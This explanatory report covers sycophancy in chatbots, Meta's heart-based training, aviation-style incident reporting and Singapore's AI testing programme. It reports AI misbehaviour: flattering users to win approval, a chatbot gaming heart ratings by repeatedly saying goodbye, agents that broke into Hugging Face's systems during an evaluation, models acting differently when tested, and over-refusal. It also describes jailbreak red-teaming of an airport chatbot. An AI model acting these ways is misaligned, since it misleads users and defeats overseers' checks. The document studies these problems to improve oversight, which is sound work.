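In Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, four employees say users preferred this version and were more likely to come back to it daily. The Decoder, summarising a New York Times investigation, reports that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone told colleagues the model was too sycophantic, and managers released it anyway to improve engagement. But OpenAI says its testers never explicitly flagged sycophancy and that some were more concerned about tone and style. The accounts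 agree that experienced people had doubts and that favourable user data outweighed those doubts.

By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives before each conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. It then promised to treat behaviour problems, including those of personality and deception, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also added sycophancy tests to the launch process, planned to let volunteers try some releases early, and said it would give more weight to testers' impressions.

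### How a small weight can reverse a ranking

Suppose someone shows a chatbot a business plan for a café that leaves out the rent, and asks whether the plan is ready for investors. One answer points out the omission and explains that the café would lose money, while another praises the plan.

The main reward, for accuracy and helpfulness, is 0.70 for the correct answer and 0.60 for the flattering one, which is well written and has some useful advice on marketing. The predicted chance of a thumbs-up is 0.30 for the correct answer and 0.90 for the flattering one. The developers add the two signals, with a weight $w$ on approval:

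$$r = \text{main reward} + w \times \text{approval}$$

To find out how training on this reward would change the model, we can use a standard idealised formula from Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*:

$$\pi(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{base}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_{\text{base}}$ is the probability of an answer before this training, $\pi$ is the probability afterwards, and $\beta$ measures how strongly the training favours high rewards. In this example, the model initially gives each answer half the time, and $\beta$ is 20.

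| Weight on approval | Correct answer's reward | Flattering answer's reward | Share of flattering answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 12% |
| 0.1 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 31% |
| 0.2 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 60% |
| 0.3 | 0.79 | 0.87 | 83% |

The ranking reverses when $w$ exceeds $(0.70 - 0.60)/(0.90 - 0.30)$, or about 0.17. If the main reward separated the answers by only 0.01, a weight of 0.017 would reverse the ranking. At a weight of 0.1, the correct answer still ranks first, but the model flatters the user more than twice as often as it would without the new signal. Developers who checked only which answer scored higher would miss the increase in flattery.

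Shapira and colleagues prove more generally that training makes a model more likely to agree with a false belief exactly when, among the answers it already gives, agreement correlates positively with $e^{\beta r}$. They also looked for this pattern in public reward models. They took factual questions, added a user's mistaken view, and had a language model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected them. On 30% to 40% of prompts, the reward models scored the agreeing answers higher on average.

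They then had a model write several answers to each prompt and kept the one with the highest reward. As the number of answers increased, sycophancy rose on prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others. Stronger optimisation can therefore make a model more or less honest, depending on what the reward already favours.

### Feedback as a target and as evidence

Developers can train a model to receive fewer thumbs-downs, or they can read the conversations that received them to find out what went wrong and why no test had caught it. Training on the ratings takes much less work, because nobody has to know why the user was unhappy. It works reasonably well when users can recognise a bad answer, as when code doesn't run.

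User feedback is a poor training signal when people like answers that are bad for them. In the experiments in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated a sycophantic model higher for quality and trust than a non-sycophantic one, and said they were more likely to use it again. But the sycophantic model made them less willing to repair a conflict with another person, and its answers were less likely to mention that person or their point of view. A developer who trained on these ratings would have reinforced the harm, even though every participant answered honestly.

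Training a model on user feedback also makes that feedback less useful for testing it. OpenAI's A/B tests measured thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage. The update had trained the model to earn more thumbs-up, so it could be expected to do well in these tests whether its answers had improved or merely become more agreeable. The testers' unease was more informative because the model had not been trained to please them.

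OpenAI also learned from users' complaints after the release that its launch process lacked a test, and that many people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use the company had not made a priority. Later in 2025, an addendum to its safety report on GPT-5 described new evaluations, including one for emotional reliance on the model. This work was part of a project on which OpenAI consulted more than 170 mental health experts. The GPT-5 report itself includes tests made of conversations that resemble real use.

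The lack of a sycophancy test before launch was mostly an ordinary oversight. Researchers had published such tests well before April 2025, and OpenAI could have run one. It is harder to find a training method that discourages flattery without also discouraging models from agreeing with users when they are right, as they often are.

### Measuring sycophancy

*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026) addresses the measurement half of this problem. Its automated grader first assesses whether the user's claim deserves agreement, then rates the answer on a seven-point scale from strong challenge to explicit validation. The grader matched human judgments on about 92% of examples.

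The team at Meta applied it to three public datasets in which people had chosen between answers. The gap in the table is the percentage of comparisons in which people chose the more agreeable answer, minus the percentage in which they chose the less agreeable one.

| Dataset | Who chose | Gap overall | Gap when the user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Paid crowdworkers | +10.6 | +3.4 |
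| Chatbot Arena | Users of a public website | +8.6 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | Annotators in five countries | +1.5 | −2.3 |

People don't seem to prefer flattery in general. The overall gaps are modest, and much of the preference for agreeable answers occurs where agreement was appropriate. But visitors to Chatbot Arena often chose the more validating answer when a user was wrong about a moral or personal matter. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that raters favour agreement most when they wrote the prompt themselves, because they share its mistake. Chatbot Arena fits this, since its visitors judge answers to their own prompts, but the datasets differ in too many other ways to test the idea. If the conjecture is right, thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings are an especially risky training signal, because ChatGPT users always rate answers to their own questions.

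Replacing people with an AI judge doesn't necessarily prevent sycophancy. Bhattacharjee and colleagues had a language model write scoring instructions for desirable qualities such as empathy. The judge's instructions for social harmony were to reward answers that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". Training a small model on instructions for 20 such qualities led to inappropriate agreement in 39.9% of test cases, compared with 36.9% for instructions that favoured the opposite qualities. The team had picked these qualities because they seemed likely to cause sycophancy, and qualities chosen at random had effects in both directions.

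Information about the user had a larger effect. Across 14 models, a one-paragraph profile placed directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 percentage points. The increase ranged from 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus to 21.4 for GPT-4o Mini. OpenAI had also noticed that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made sycophancy worse. The profiles were synthetic, so these figures don't show how often real users get inappropriate agreement.

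### Reducing it

The obvious remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward when the model agrees with a false belief. Shapira and colleagues derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making a model more sycophantic. In the café example with a weight of 0.2, the penalty is 0.02, the difference between the two rewards. It would bring flattering answers down from 60% to 50%, their share before training. Training on the main reward alone would have reduced them to 12%, so preventing an increase is a weak goal. The penalty also requires a program that reliably detects agreement, and Shapira and colleagues did not test it experimentally.

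*Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) describes a method that needs no new human ratings. The researchers took multiple-choice questions and made a second version of each in which the user says they like a wrong answer. One form of the method trains the model on its own responses to the original questions, so it learns to answer as if the user had expressed no preference. To check for side effects, they measured how often the model picked the user's suggestion and how accurate it was on the original questions.

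A model that ignored everything users said would do well on the first measure but be useless to someone who had pointed out a real mistake. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) warns of this danger. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) try to avoid it by rewarding the model separately for resisting social pressure and for responding to evidence. On an existing test, their method reduced sycophancy toward answers suggested by the user by up to 17 points, although the training had not included that kind of pressure.

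In *SWAY*, Bhalla and Gligorić (2026) found that telling a model not to be sycophantic helps moderately and can backfire. It worked better to have models consider what they would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. This brought sycophancy close to zero on their measure in six models, which still responded to genuine evidence.

### The case for using ratings

Labellers are in some respects a poor substitute for users, because they follow a company's guidelines and judge answers to questions they didn't need answered. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) therefore argue that developers should also train on signals from users, and they report the results of Meta doing so with its own chatbot.

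Meta trained a model to predict which of its chatbot's answers users would mark with a heart emoji. Only about 0.1% of answers receive a heart, but that still provided 100,000 training examples. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the model's average score closely tracked how often users gave hearts, with a correlation of 0.95. Meta can therefore estimate before a release whether users will react better or worse to the new version. The correlation doesn't show that hearts measure the quality of advice, and the model was poor at telling true answers from false ones.

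The team then trained three versions of a chatbot, each with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety, and tested them on real users with at least a million prompts per version.

| Weight on hearts | Change in rate of hearts | Change in helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant conversation, so the model learned to say goodbye. When hearts had the highest weight in training, it sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, even when the user had typed gibberish. Its tone also became more cheerful, and the largest gains came in role-play, relationship support and companionship, where flattery is a particular risk. Han and colleagues consider the version with the middle weight a good compromise, but its gain is uncertain, with a 95% confidence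 interval from about 1% to 19%.

Some users want a warmer chatbot. When OpenAI announced in January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o, people protested, partly because they found its successor cold (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). Only 0.1% of ChatGPT users still used GPT-4o every day. Developers should not treat this preference as a mistake, but it is hard to make a chatbot warmer without side effects. A 2026 paper in *Nature* by Lujain Ibrahim and colleagues found that training language models to be warm can make them less accurate and more sycophantic.

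Han and colleagues suggest replacing the weighted sum with a constraint, so that hearts count only among answers that already score well on helpfulness. If answers about the café had to reach 0.65 on the main reward before hearts counted, the flattering answer could not win, however much weight hearts were given. But the constraint would fail if the main reward also failed to account for the missing rent.

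## Arrangements that connect users with researchers

A developer who sees a thumbs-down learns that somebody disliked an answer but not why. To find out, the developer needs to hear from someone who saw the failure and understood it, but such people often have good reason to keep quiet or don't know whom to tell. Organisations have tried to fix this by collecting reports, matching companies with specialist testers, having doctors write scoring criteria, and giving outside evaluators desks at AI companies.

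### The Aviation Safety Reporting System

On 1 December 1974, a TWA airliner approaching Dulles Airport near Washington hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an instruction from air traffic control and descended too soon. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. United warned its own pilots, but according to NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026), no system existed for passing such details to other airlines. Linda Connell, who later directed NASA's safety reporting system, says in AOPA's *Secret is safe* that United also told the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which said it didn't know what to do with the information.

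The FAA opened a reporting programme in 1975 and received no reports in six months. Pilots would have been confessing their mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licences, and their union told the FAA that it could not be the recipient. The FAA then asked NASA, which does aviation research and has no power to punish pilots, to run a new system. The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) opened in April 1976 with FAA funding. It works like this:

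1. A pilot, air traffic controller, mechanic or anyone else in aviation describes what happened in their own words.
2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. The staff includes experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics, who can telephone the reporter to ask for details.
3. If the report describes a hazard, the analysts send an alert, without names, to an organisation that could remove it.
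4. They return the part of the form with the reporter's name as proof of filing, take out anything else that could identify the person, and destroy the original.
5. They put selected reports in a public database for researchers and print extracts in a monthly newsletter.

The telephone call helps with the problem von Hippel described, that nobody can tell beforehand which details will matter.

Reporters get limited protection in return. According to NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing*, the FAA can still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't impose a fine or suspend the pilot's certificate if the pilot reported the violation within ten days and it was inadvertent, was the pilot's first in five years, and involved no crime, accident or lack of competence. This gives people a selfish reason to report, but evidently not their only one, since Connell says about 42% of reports don't involve broken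 rules.

NASA can tell others about a hazard but cannot make anyone remove it. *NASA aviation safety reporting system* (Billings, Lauber and colleagues, 1976) reports that the staff produced 130 alert bulletins from the 1,464 reports received in the first quarter. The FAA and others had responded to 108 of the bulletins and were acting on 70, just over half of the 130. Many of the fixes are small. After one alert, Los Angeles International Airport agreed to enlarge a painted X so that pilots would not think a piece of pavement was in use. A solar power plant in the California desert eventually repositioned its mirrors after pilots reported blinding glare.

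In February 2026 the system received 8,846 reports and issued 36 alerts, about one for every 250 reports. The other reports are still useful when researchers read many of them together. NASA says the system was key to developing crew resource management, which trains crews to share information and question one another's decisions. It also contributed to a 1981 rule that forbids non-essential conversation during critical phases of flight. NASA traces TCAS, the collision-warning system that ACAS X is meant to succeed, back to these reports, although engineers had worked on airborne collision warnings since the 1950s. These are NASA's judgments of its own programme, and it concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports prevented.

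The programme does all this with a fairly small staff, 28 full- and part-time employees at the time of AOPA's article. AIN's *Happy 30th to Safety Reporting System* (2006) reports that trade groups had helped the year before to prevent a funding cut that could have halted the programme.

NASA's *ASRS*, an earlier paper about the system, warns against treating voluntary reports as a representative sample. If reports of a confusing chart double, the chart may be causing twice as many mistakes, or a newsletter article may have reminded pilots to report them. The paper also explains that airlines' own reporting programmes can't replace a national one, because employees may be less frank with their employer, the company may be tempted to suppress embarrassing information, and other companies don't learn from the reports. AI developers that collect complaints about their own models face the same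 temptation to suppress embarrassing information.

### Incident databases and flaw disclosure

The AI Incident Database, which Sean McGregor described in *Preventing Repeated Real World AI Failures by Cataloging Incidents* (2020), is modeled on aviation's incident databases. Anyone can submit a public account of harm or near-harm involving an AI system, and editors group accounts of the same event. Product teams can search the database for ways similar products have failed.

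Most of the entries come from news stories, so they lack much of what makes pilots' reports useful to researchers. A journalist can usually find out who was hurt, but rarely which training data or alert threshold was responsible. A wrong prediction that a nurse catches in time doesn't make the news. The asthma rule would probably never have entered such a database, because the networks never reached a clinic. The editors also lack the backing of a regulator like the FAA, so they can't offer immunity or expect a company to respond.

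Shayne Longpre, Kevin Klyman and colleagues (2025) proposed something closer to the aviation model in *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough*. They are concerned with outside testers who find flaws in general-purpose AI systems. Such a tester may not know where to send a report. The company's terms of use may forbid the test that revealed the flaw, so the tester risks losing their account or facing a lawsuit. The same flaw often affects several companies' models, but a tester who writes to one company has not warned the others. The proposal has three parts:

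- a standard report form, which asks for such things as the system and version, how to reproduce the flaw and whom it could affect, along with rules of conduct for testers
- disclosure programmes at AI companies that accept more than security bugs and promise not to pursue people who test in good faith
- a coordination centre that passes each report to every company and organisation it concerns

The FAA forgives pilots for their own mistakes, whereas Longpre and colleagues want companies to give legal protection to people who look for other people's mistakes. Reports of AI flaws also pose a problem that pilots' reports don't, because instructions for reproducing a flaw can help criminals exploit it as well as help researchers study it. Security researchers usually handle this by telling the company privately and publishing after it has had time to repair the software. A developer may not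 be able to repair a model as cleanly, because the flaw may appear in only some of the model's answers and training that removes it can create new flaws.

In July 2026, the victim of a serious AI failure was the first to report it publicly. Between 11 and 13 July, AI agents, which are models that carry out tasks on their own, broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July. According to OpenAI's technical report, the company found on 20 July that the agents were probably its own, from an evaluation of their hacking ability. OpenAI announced on 18 August that it had paused part of its training for two weeks, and published its findings on 26 August alongside reports by two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research.

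A coordination centre could have passed Hugging Face's warning to every major developer at once and asked each to check its own tests. This might have shortened the four days between the disclosure and OpenAI's discovery, although a developer would still have had to recognise its own agents from the description.

### Singapore's paired testing

In February 2025, Singapore began a pilot in which specialists looked for failures in generative AI applications instead of relying on people to notice and report them. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government's Infocomm Media Development Authority, matched 17 organisations that had built or deployed such applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The deployers included a hospital, banks and an airport. According to the foundation's *Global AI Assurance Pilot* (2025), the application had to be in use or being prepared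 for use, the tester had to be independent of the organisation that built or deployed it, and the test had to cover the whole application, not just the language model inside it.

The deployers knew which errors would be serious. A Malaysian company worried that its customer service chatbot might offend religious and racial sensitivities. Standard Chartered, a bank, worried that a tool for writing emails to wealthy clients might break the rules on investment advice. No standard benchmark covers such risks, and the testers rarely used standard benchmarks except to check for generally harmful content. For 13 of the 17 applications, it was hard to find or generate relevant test data.

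Even a score that many testers use, the "faithfulness" of a summary to its source, could mislead. Some versions check that the source supports every statement, and others check only that it contradicts none. If a medical record doesn't mention smoking, a summary that calls the patient a non-smoker would fail the first check and pass the second. A domain expert has to decide which check is appropriate.

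Most pairs spent 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks and used a few hundred test cases. That is enough to find common failures but not to rule out rare ones. If an application fails independently on a fraction $p$ of prompts, the chance of seeing at least one failure in $n$ prompts is

$$1 - (1-p)^n$$

In an article in the foundation's report, the testing firm Guardrails AI says that about 10,000 prompts will catch a failure that occurs 0.01% of the time with 99.99% confidence. If prompts fail independently, 10,000 prompts give only a 63% chance of seeing such a failure, and 99.99% confidence takes about 92,000. If a test of 300 prompts produces no failures, the failure rate is below about 1%, with 95% confidence. A chatbot that answers a million questions a year could still give nearly 10,000 wrong answers.

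### Checking a hospital's summaries in two stages

Changi General Hospital uses a language model to summarise reports on colonoscopies and tissue samples, and to recommend when the patient should be examined again, which it is supposed to do according to American guidelines. The hospital wanted to use the system on a large scale without someone checking every summary, and had been scoring it with an off-the-shelf measure of summary quality. Such a measure may weight all facts equally, although a wrong number of polyps can make the whole summary useless.

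AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes in more detail how the consulting company SoftServe tested the system. Hospital staff and medical experts prepared correct answers for about 100 anonymised cases. SoftServe compared eight facts that the model had extracted, such as the number and size of polyps, with the prepared answers, and then compared the recommendations. It also wrote the guidelines as a short program, which worked out what the extracted facts implied. The whole exercise took about 30 hours.

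Sometimes the recommendation was right even though the model had got a fact wrong. This can happen because the guidelines give the same advice for different findings. They recommend that a patient return in three years after either five to ten small adenomas, a common type of polyp, or a single adenoma of 10 mm or more. Suppose a patient has six adenomas and the model reads the largest as 8 mm when it is 12 mm. The recommendation is still three years, so a test of recommendations alone would miss the error. If the next patient has only one adenoma and the model makes the same mistake, it will recommend waiting seven to ten years instead of three.

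Engineers have long tested the stages of a program separately, but this was a new setting for the technique. Other hospitals could use it wherever a model extracts facts and a written rule determines what to do with them. But the results are confidential, so they can't find out how often the model was wrong. SoftServe also found that its program left out some unusual cases, and that 100 cases were too few to represent the variety of the hospital's reports. Adding more cases requires labels from experts, who are busy.

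### Testing an airport chatbot

AI Verify Foundation's *AskMax* (2025) describes a test of a chatbot that answers travellers' questions at Singapore's Changi Airport. PRISM Eval, a firm in Paris, tried to make the chatbot produce harmful content in six categories, such as hate and illegal activities. Its program sent about 27,000 hostile prompts, using the chatbot's replies to refine later attempts. A language model scored each reply from −2 for a complete refusal to +4 for detailed harmful information, and PRISM Eval counted 3 or more as a successful attack. The firm and the airport each spent about 50 hours on the test, and the chatbot's developer spent about a week connecting the chatbot to PRISM Eval's program.

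PRISM Eval measures robustness by the average number of steps it takes to get a bad answer. The airport could not tell from this whether its chatbot was safe enough, because nobody has established how many steps a public chatbot should withstand. PRISM Eval compared the chatbot with ordinary language models, but these lack its filters and access to airport information, so the airport judged the result against its own expectations. The pilot identified this methodological gap but did not resolve it.

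A chatbot that refused every request would have done perfectly on PRISM Eval's test, so Guardrails AI also tested for over-refusal, which is when a chatbot declines a question it has the information to answer. It simulated about 100 conversations on each topic and also looked for toxic language and false statements. To find false statements, its program split each reply into claims and looked for each one in the airport's documents. Guardrails AI spent three or four rounds adjusting its automated judges to the criteria it had discussed with the airport. Partway through, the team changed its priorities because the simulations revealed recurring problems it had not planned for.

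### From pilot to sandbox

On 7 July 2025 the organisers turned the pilot into a permanent programme, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox. An OECD listing, *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026), says that each pair has up to three months for its tests and must then publish a case study or report. To qualify, an AI application must teach the organisers something new, for example because it is a new type of product or carries a new type of risk. AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025) says that regulators in Singapore can observe unless a participant objects, and that participants should not expect a certificate. Testers may charge for their work, and the organisers were planning to pay part of the fee.

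By May 2026 the programme had tested 30 applications, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange @ ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). The latest group contained 13, so the total apparently includes the pilot's 17. Changi General Hospital returned with another application, a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about treatment guidelines. Its return is a modest sign that the hospital found its first test worthwhile.

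The main product so far is guidance on how to test AI systems. In the AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*, pilot participants ask for standards that would let two testers reach the same result on the same system, and for a way to recognise competent testers. The organisers responded with a voluntary guide to testing for four common risks, including false statements and data leaks. In May 2026, Singapore also announced a programme to accredit testing firms.

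The Singapore programme names its participants but mostly withholds their results, whereas ASRS publishes what went wrong without identifying who was involved. Companies might not volunteer if the programme published their results, and some testers were also reluctant to reveal much about their methods, which they sell. But a methods researcher who reads all the case studies will learn what worried each deployer and how the tester measured it, and hardly anything about which systems failed or how often. The organisers chose not to ask for the results, though they could collect them confidentially and publish totals without names, as NASA does with pilots' reports.

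### HealthBench

Companies can also ask experts to build a test that anyone can run. Rahul Arora and colleagues at OpenAI released one such test, HealthBench, in May 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians who had practised in 60 countries helped write the criteria for judging a model's answers. The conversations involve both patients and health workers, and cover topics such as emergencies, uncertain diagnoses and advice for places with few medical resources.

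Most medical benchmarks before it used exam questions with one correct answer. HealthBench instead has a separate list of criteria for every conversation, 48,562 in total, or about 185 per physician. Each criterion is worth between −10 and 10 points, with negative points for things a good answer should avoid. The score for conversation $i$ is

$$s_i = \frac{\sum_j m_{ij}\, p_{ij}}{\sum_j \max(0,\, p_{ij})}$$

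where $p_{ij}$ is the number of points for criterion $j$, and $m_{ij}$ is 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. The model's overall score is the average over all conversations, with a minimum of zero.

Suppose someone writes that their father's speech is slurred and one of his arms has gone weak, and asks whether to wait until morning. These are signs of a stroke. The criteria in this invented example are:

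| Criterion | Points | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to call an ambulance now | +10 | Yes | Yes |
| Says to note when the symptoms began | +5 | No | No |
| Uses plain language | +3 | Yes | Yes |
| Suggests giving aspirin, which is dangerous if the stroke is a bleed | −8 | Yes | No |
| Score | | 5/18 = 28% | 13/18 = 72% |

A test that only checked whether the model recognised an emergency would rate the two answers equally.

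Doctors cannot read every answer from every new model, so OpenAI used GPT-4.1 to judge which criteria an answer meets. The researchers checked its grading on 34 criteria for which several doctors had judged the same answers. GPT-4.1 agreed with the doctors about as well as they agreed with one another.

When the benchmark was released, OpenAI's o3 scored 60%, ahead of xAI's Grok 3 at 54% and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at 52%. GPT-4o, from the previous year, scored 32%. On 1,000 difficult conversations selected by the researchers, the best model at the time scored 32%, and OpenAI reported 46% for GPT-5 in August 2025.

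Physicians who wrote answers without help scored well below the best models. The criteria reward thorough written replies, which a physician in a clinic seldom has time or reason to produce, so the lower scores don't mean that the physicians are worse doctors.

In *Rethinking Evidence Hierarchies in Medical Language Benchmarks* (2025), Fred Mutisya, Shikoh Gitau and colleagues criticise HealthBench's criteria for relying on the opinions of individual physicians, which may reflect regional habits or personal error. They would prefer criteria based on clinical guidelines that grade the strength of the evidence. The objection is serious, given how little the German doctors agreed about which graphs to keep in a model. But guidelines don't cover everything people ask, and they would be little help in judging whether a reply is clear to a frightened relative.

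In *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025), Anisha Gunjal and colleagues trained a model by rewarding it for meeting criteria like these, and its HealthBench score went up. The technique is useful in any field where experts can describe a good answer but no program can check it. But training this way makes the benchmark less informative, for the same reason that training on thumbs-up ratings spoils them as a test. A model that has learned what graders reward may give longer and more cautious answers without giving better advice.

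HealthBench can't show whether patients do better. Even in the Penda trial, where experts reviewed the care of real patients and found better decisions, there was no clear reduction in treatment failures.

### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outside testers often received only the final version of a company's new model, shortly before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such a test could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A model can do damage while only the company's staff are using it. The risk also depends on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every use of the model, and outsiders can't examine these with access to the model alone. A model may also detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Apollo evaluates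 models and is preparing to become an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in this conclusion, but its reasons are sound.

In September 2026, Anthropic committed to giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees' access, and OpenAI promised to do the same. OpenAI has since published principles for third-party assessments. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, had begun to receive such access.

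The METR team has six members. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they have company hardware, office space, and internal tools broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's risk assessors. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying a TechCrunch report, describes three levels of access.

| Level | Access | Right to publish |
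|---|---|---|
| Lowest, including SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit | Enough for narrow reviews | Only with Anthropic's permission |
| Middle | More information | Without approval |
| Highest, so far only METR | Close to that of an employee | Without approval, apart from limited redactions |

METR's access excludes customer data, privileged exchanges with lawyers, and the architecture of the models, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic worries that evaluators who also work for other companies might leak the architecture, but says it will generally try to share it when the stakes justify doing so. Before METR publishes, Anthropic can require cuts only in narrow categories fixed in advance. If METR considers the cuts excessive, it can say so publicly without revealing what they were.

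Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside large banks, but admits the comparison is imperfect. The greatest difference is probably that a bank cannot dismiss its examiners, who work for a regulator with legal powers, whereas METR is at Anthropic by invitation. Airlines could not dismiss NASA either, which is partly why pilots could trust it. Anthropic says its evaluators should not own shares in the company or depend on it for money, which removes one reason to be lenient. But METR needs Anthropic's cooperation to keep its access, and people who share an office with those they assess may gradually adopt their assumptions.

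But more distance from companies wouldn't help evaluators who saw too little to find anything. The most worrying failures of 2026 occurred inside companies, before any customer could have reported them. METR's access is probably worth some loss of independence to catch such failures, as long as METR can publish criticism. Its first seriously critical report will be better evidence of its freedom to do so than the terms of the agreement.

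The team's small size is another limit. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". He points out that they will receive as many documents as employees do and could spend most of their time keeping up.

Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes a more manageable design, in which the developer states its safety claims and the evaluators try to verify or refute them. If a company claimed that it monitored all internal use of a model, for instance, evaluators could search for uses that the monitoring missed. They would not have to read everything, but they would have to watch for risks that the company's claims did not cover.

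Apollo also warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if the findings have little influence on the company's decisions. OpenAI's own expert testers had access to the GPT-4o update, but their doubts about it had little influence.

METR had reviewed several of Anthropic's risk reports over the previous year, but its embedded team has only just started, so it's too early to know whether the arrangement will lead to better methods. The rules that protect Anthropic's secrets may slow the spread of any new methods. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects cannot see the embedded team's work. If the team finds a better way to test a model during training, other evaluators will have to wait until the team publishes it.

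## Why methods are or are not adopted

A method can be sound, published and free and still have no effect where people use AI. OpenAI could have run published tests for sycophancy before its April 2025 update, but it didn't. Researchers have mostly tried to find out why by asking the people who would have to do the extra work of adopting a method.

Companies call this work responsible AI, a term that covers fairness, transparency, privacy, safety and related aims. In *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026) reviewed 161 studies of how people in industry do it. They searched for peer-reviewed papers published between 2018 and August 2025, then followed citations to and from those papers until they found nothing new. They kept only studies that collected evidence from industry practitioners, which excluded papers that present a tool without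 testing it with anyone.

Of the 161 papers, 106 used interviews (with 27 people on average), three observed people at work, and two ran controlled experiments. These studies can therefore show what practitioners believe is stopping them, but rarely whether removing the obstacle would help. Participants were mostly Western, and only nine papers included anyone from Asia. Most of the studies concern older predictive models, not generative AI. All nine reviewers had published studies that qualified for the review, so they were partly reviewing their own work.

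### What has improved

In studies before about 2022, developers often discovered that a model was biased by chance or after a public complaint. Many had never heard of the fairness toolkits that researchers showed them, such as Microsoft's Fairlearn and IBM's AIF360, free programs that measure how a model treats different groups. Since 2023, practitioners have increasingly described regular testing procedures and toolkits adapted to their own products. Some employers now count good documentation towards an employee's performance targets.

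The interviewees differed between studies, so part of this change could come from who agreed to talk. The best evidence against that is a study by Vaast, who interviewed the same 26 practitioners in 2020 and 2023. These practitioners also thought the industry had begun to take AI ethics more seriously.

### Knowing which test to use

More than 120 of the papers report that practitioners lack the knowledge to do this work well, even when it is their job. For example, many who want to use a fairness toolkit don't understand the difference between disparate impact and equal opportunity, two of its standard measures.

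Disparate impact compares how often a model selects people from each group. Equal opportunity compares how often it selects the qualified people in each group:

$$\text{disparate impact ratio} = \frac{P(\text{selected} \mid B)}{P(\text{selected} \mid A)}$$

$$\text{equal opportunity: } P(\text{selected} \mid \text{qualified}, A) = P(\text{selected} \mid \text{qualified}, B)$$

Suppose a hiring model screens 100 applicants from each of two groups and selects nobody who is unqualified.

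| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Qualified applicants | 60 | 30 |
| Selected | 48 | 24 |
| Share of all applicants selected | 48% | 24% |
| Share of qualified applicants selected | 80% | 80% |

The model satisfies equal opportunity perfectly, but its disparate impact ratio is 0.5, far below the 0.8 that American employment regulators use as a rule of thumb. Choosing between the measures requires judgments that can't be automated by a toolkit, such as whether to trust the records of who is qualified. In a 2023 study that Deng and colleagues cite, many practitioners ran all the toolkit's measures without understanding them, then used the ones they had picked to argue that their model was fair.

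In another study, participants tried to remove bias by deleting sex from the data. This fails because other features carry some of the same information, which is also why deleting asthma from the pneumonia records fails.

### Time, fit and access to outsiders

More than 120 papers also report that companies give responsible AI a lower priority than building and launching products. Teams are short of staff and work to deadlines that product managers set. Start-ups have the least time to spare. Practitioners say they get more support when a regulation requires the work or a customer asks for it. The number of papers doesn't measure how serious the problem is, since almost anyone asked what would help them do their job better will mention time and money. But the complaint has recurred for six years across many companies, which makes it hard to dismiss.

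Over 100 papers describe tools and guidelines that don't fit practitioners' work. Most fairness toolkits examine a model's predictions, although bias often enters earlier, when people choose or label the data. Libraries built for classification are little help to a team whose chatbot invents facts or takes an inappropriate tone. Only 19 of 161 papers proposed something for a particular application, field or stage of development. One is Farsight, which Wang and others designed in 2024 with ten practitioners. It helps developers identify possible harms while they are building a prototype with a language model.

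Practitioners also struggle to involve people outside the company. Domain experts are expensive and busy, as the Singapore pilot's testers also found. In every study of healthcare, privacy rules made it difficult for developers to share data with the clinicians whose advice they wanted. Companies that consult users usually do so after finishing the main features. Generative AI adds another barrier. The company that trains a general-purpose model may have no access to data from people who use it through another company's product, and that other company may know little about how the model was made.

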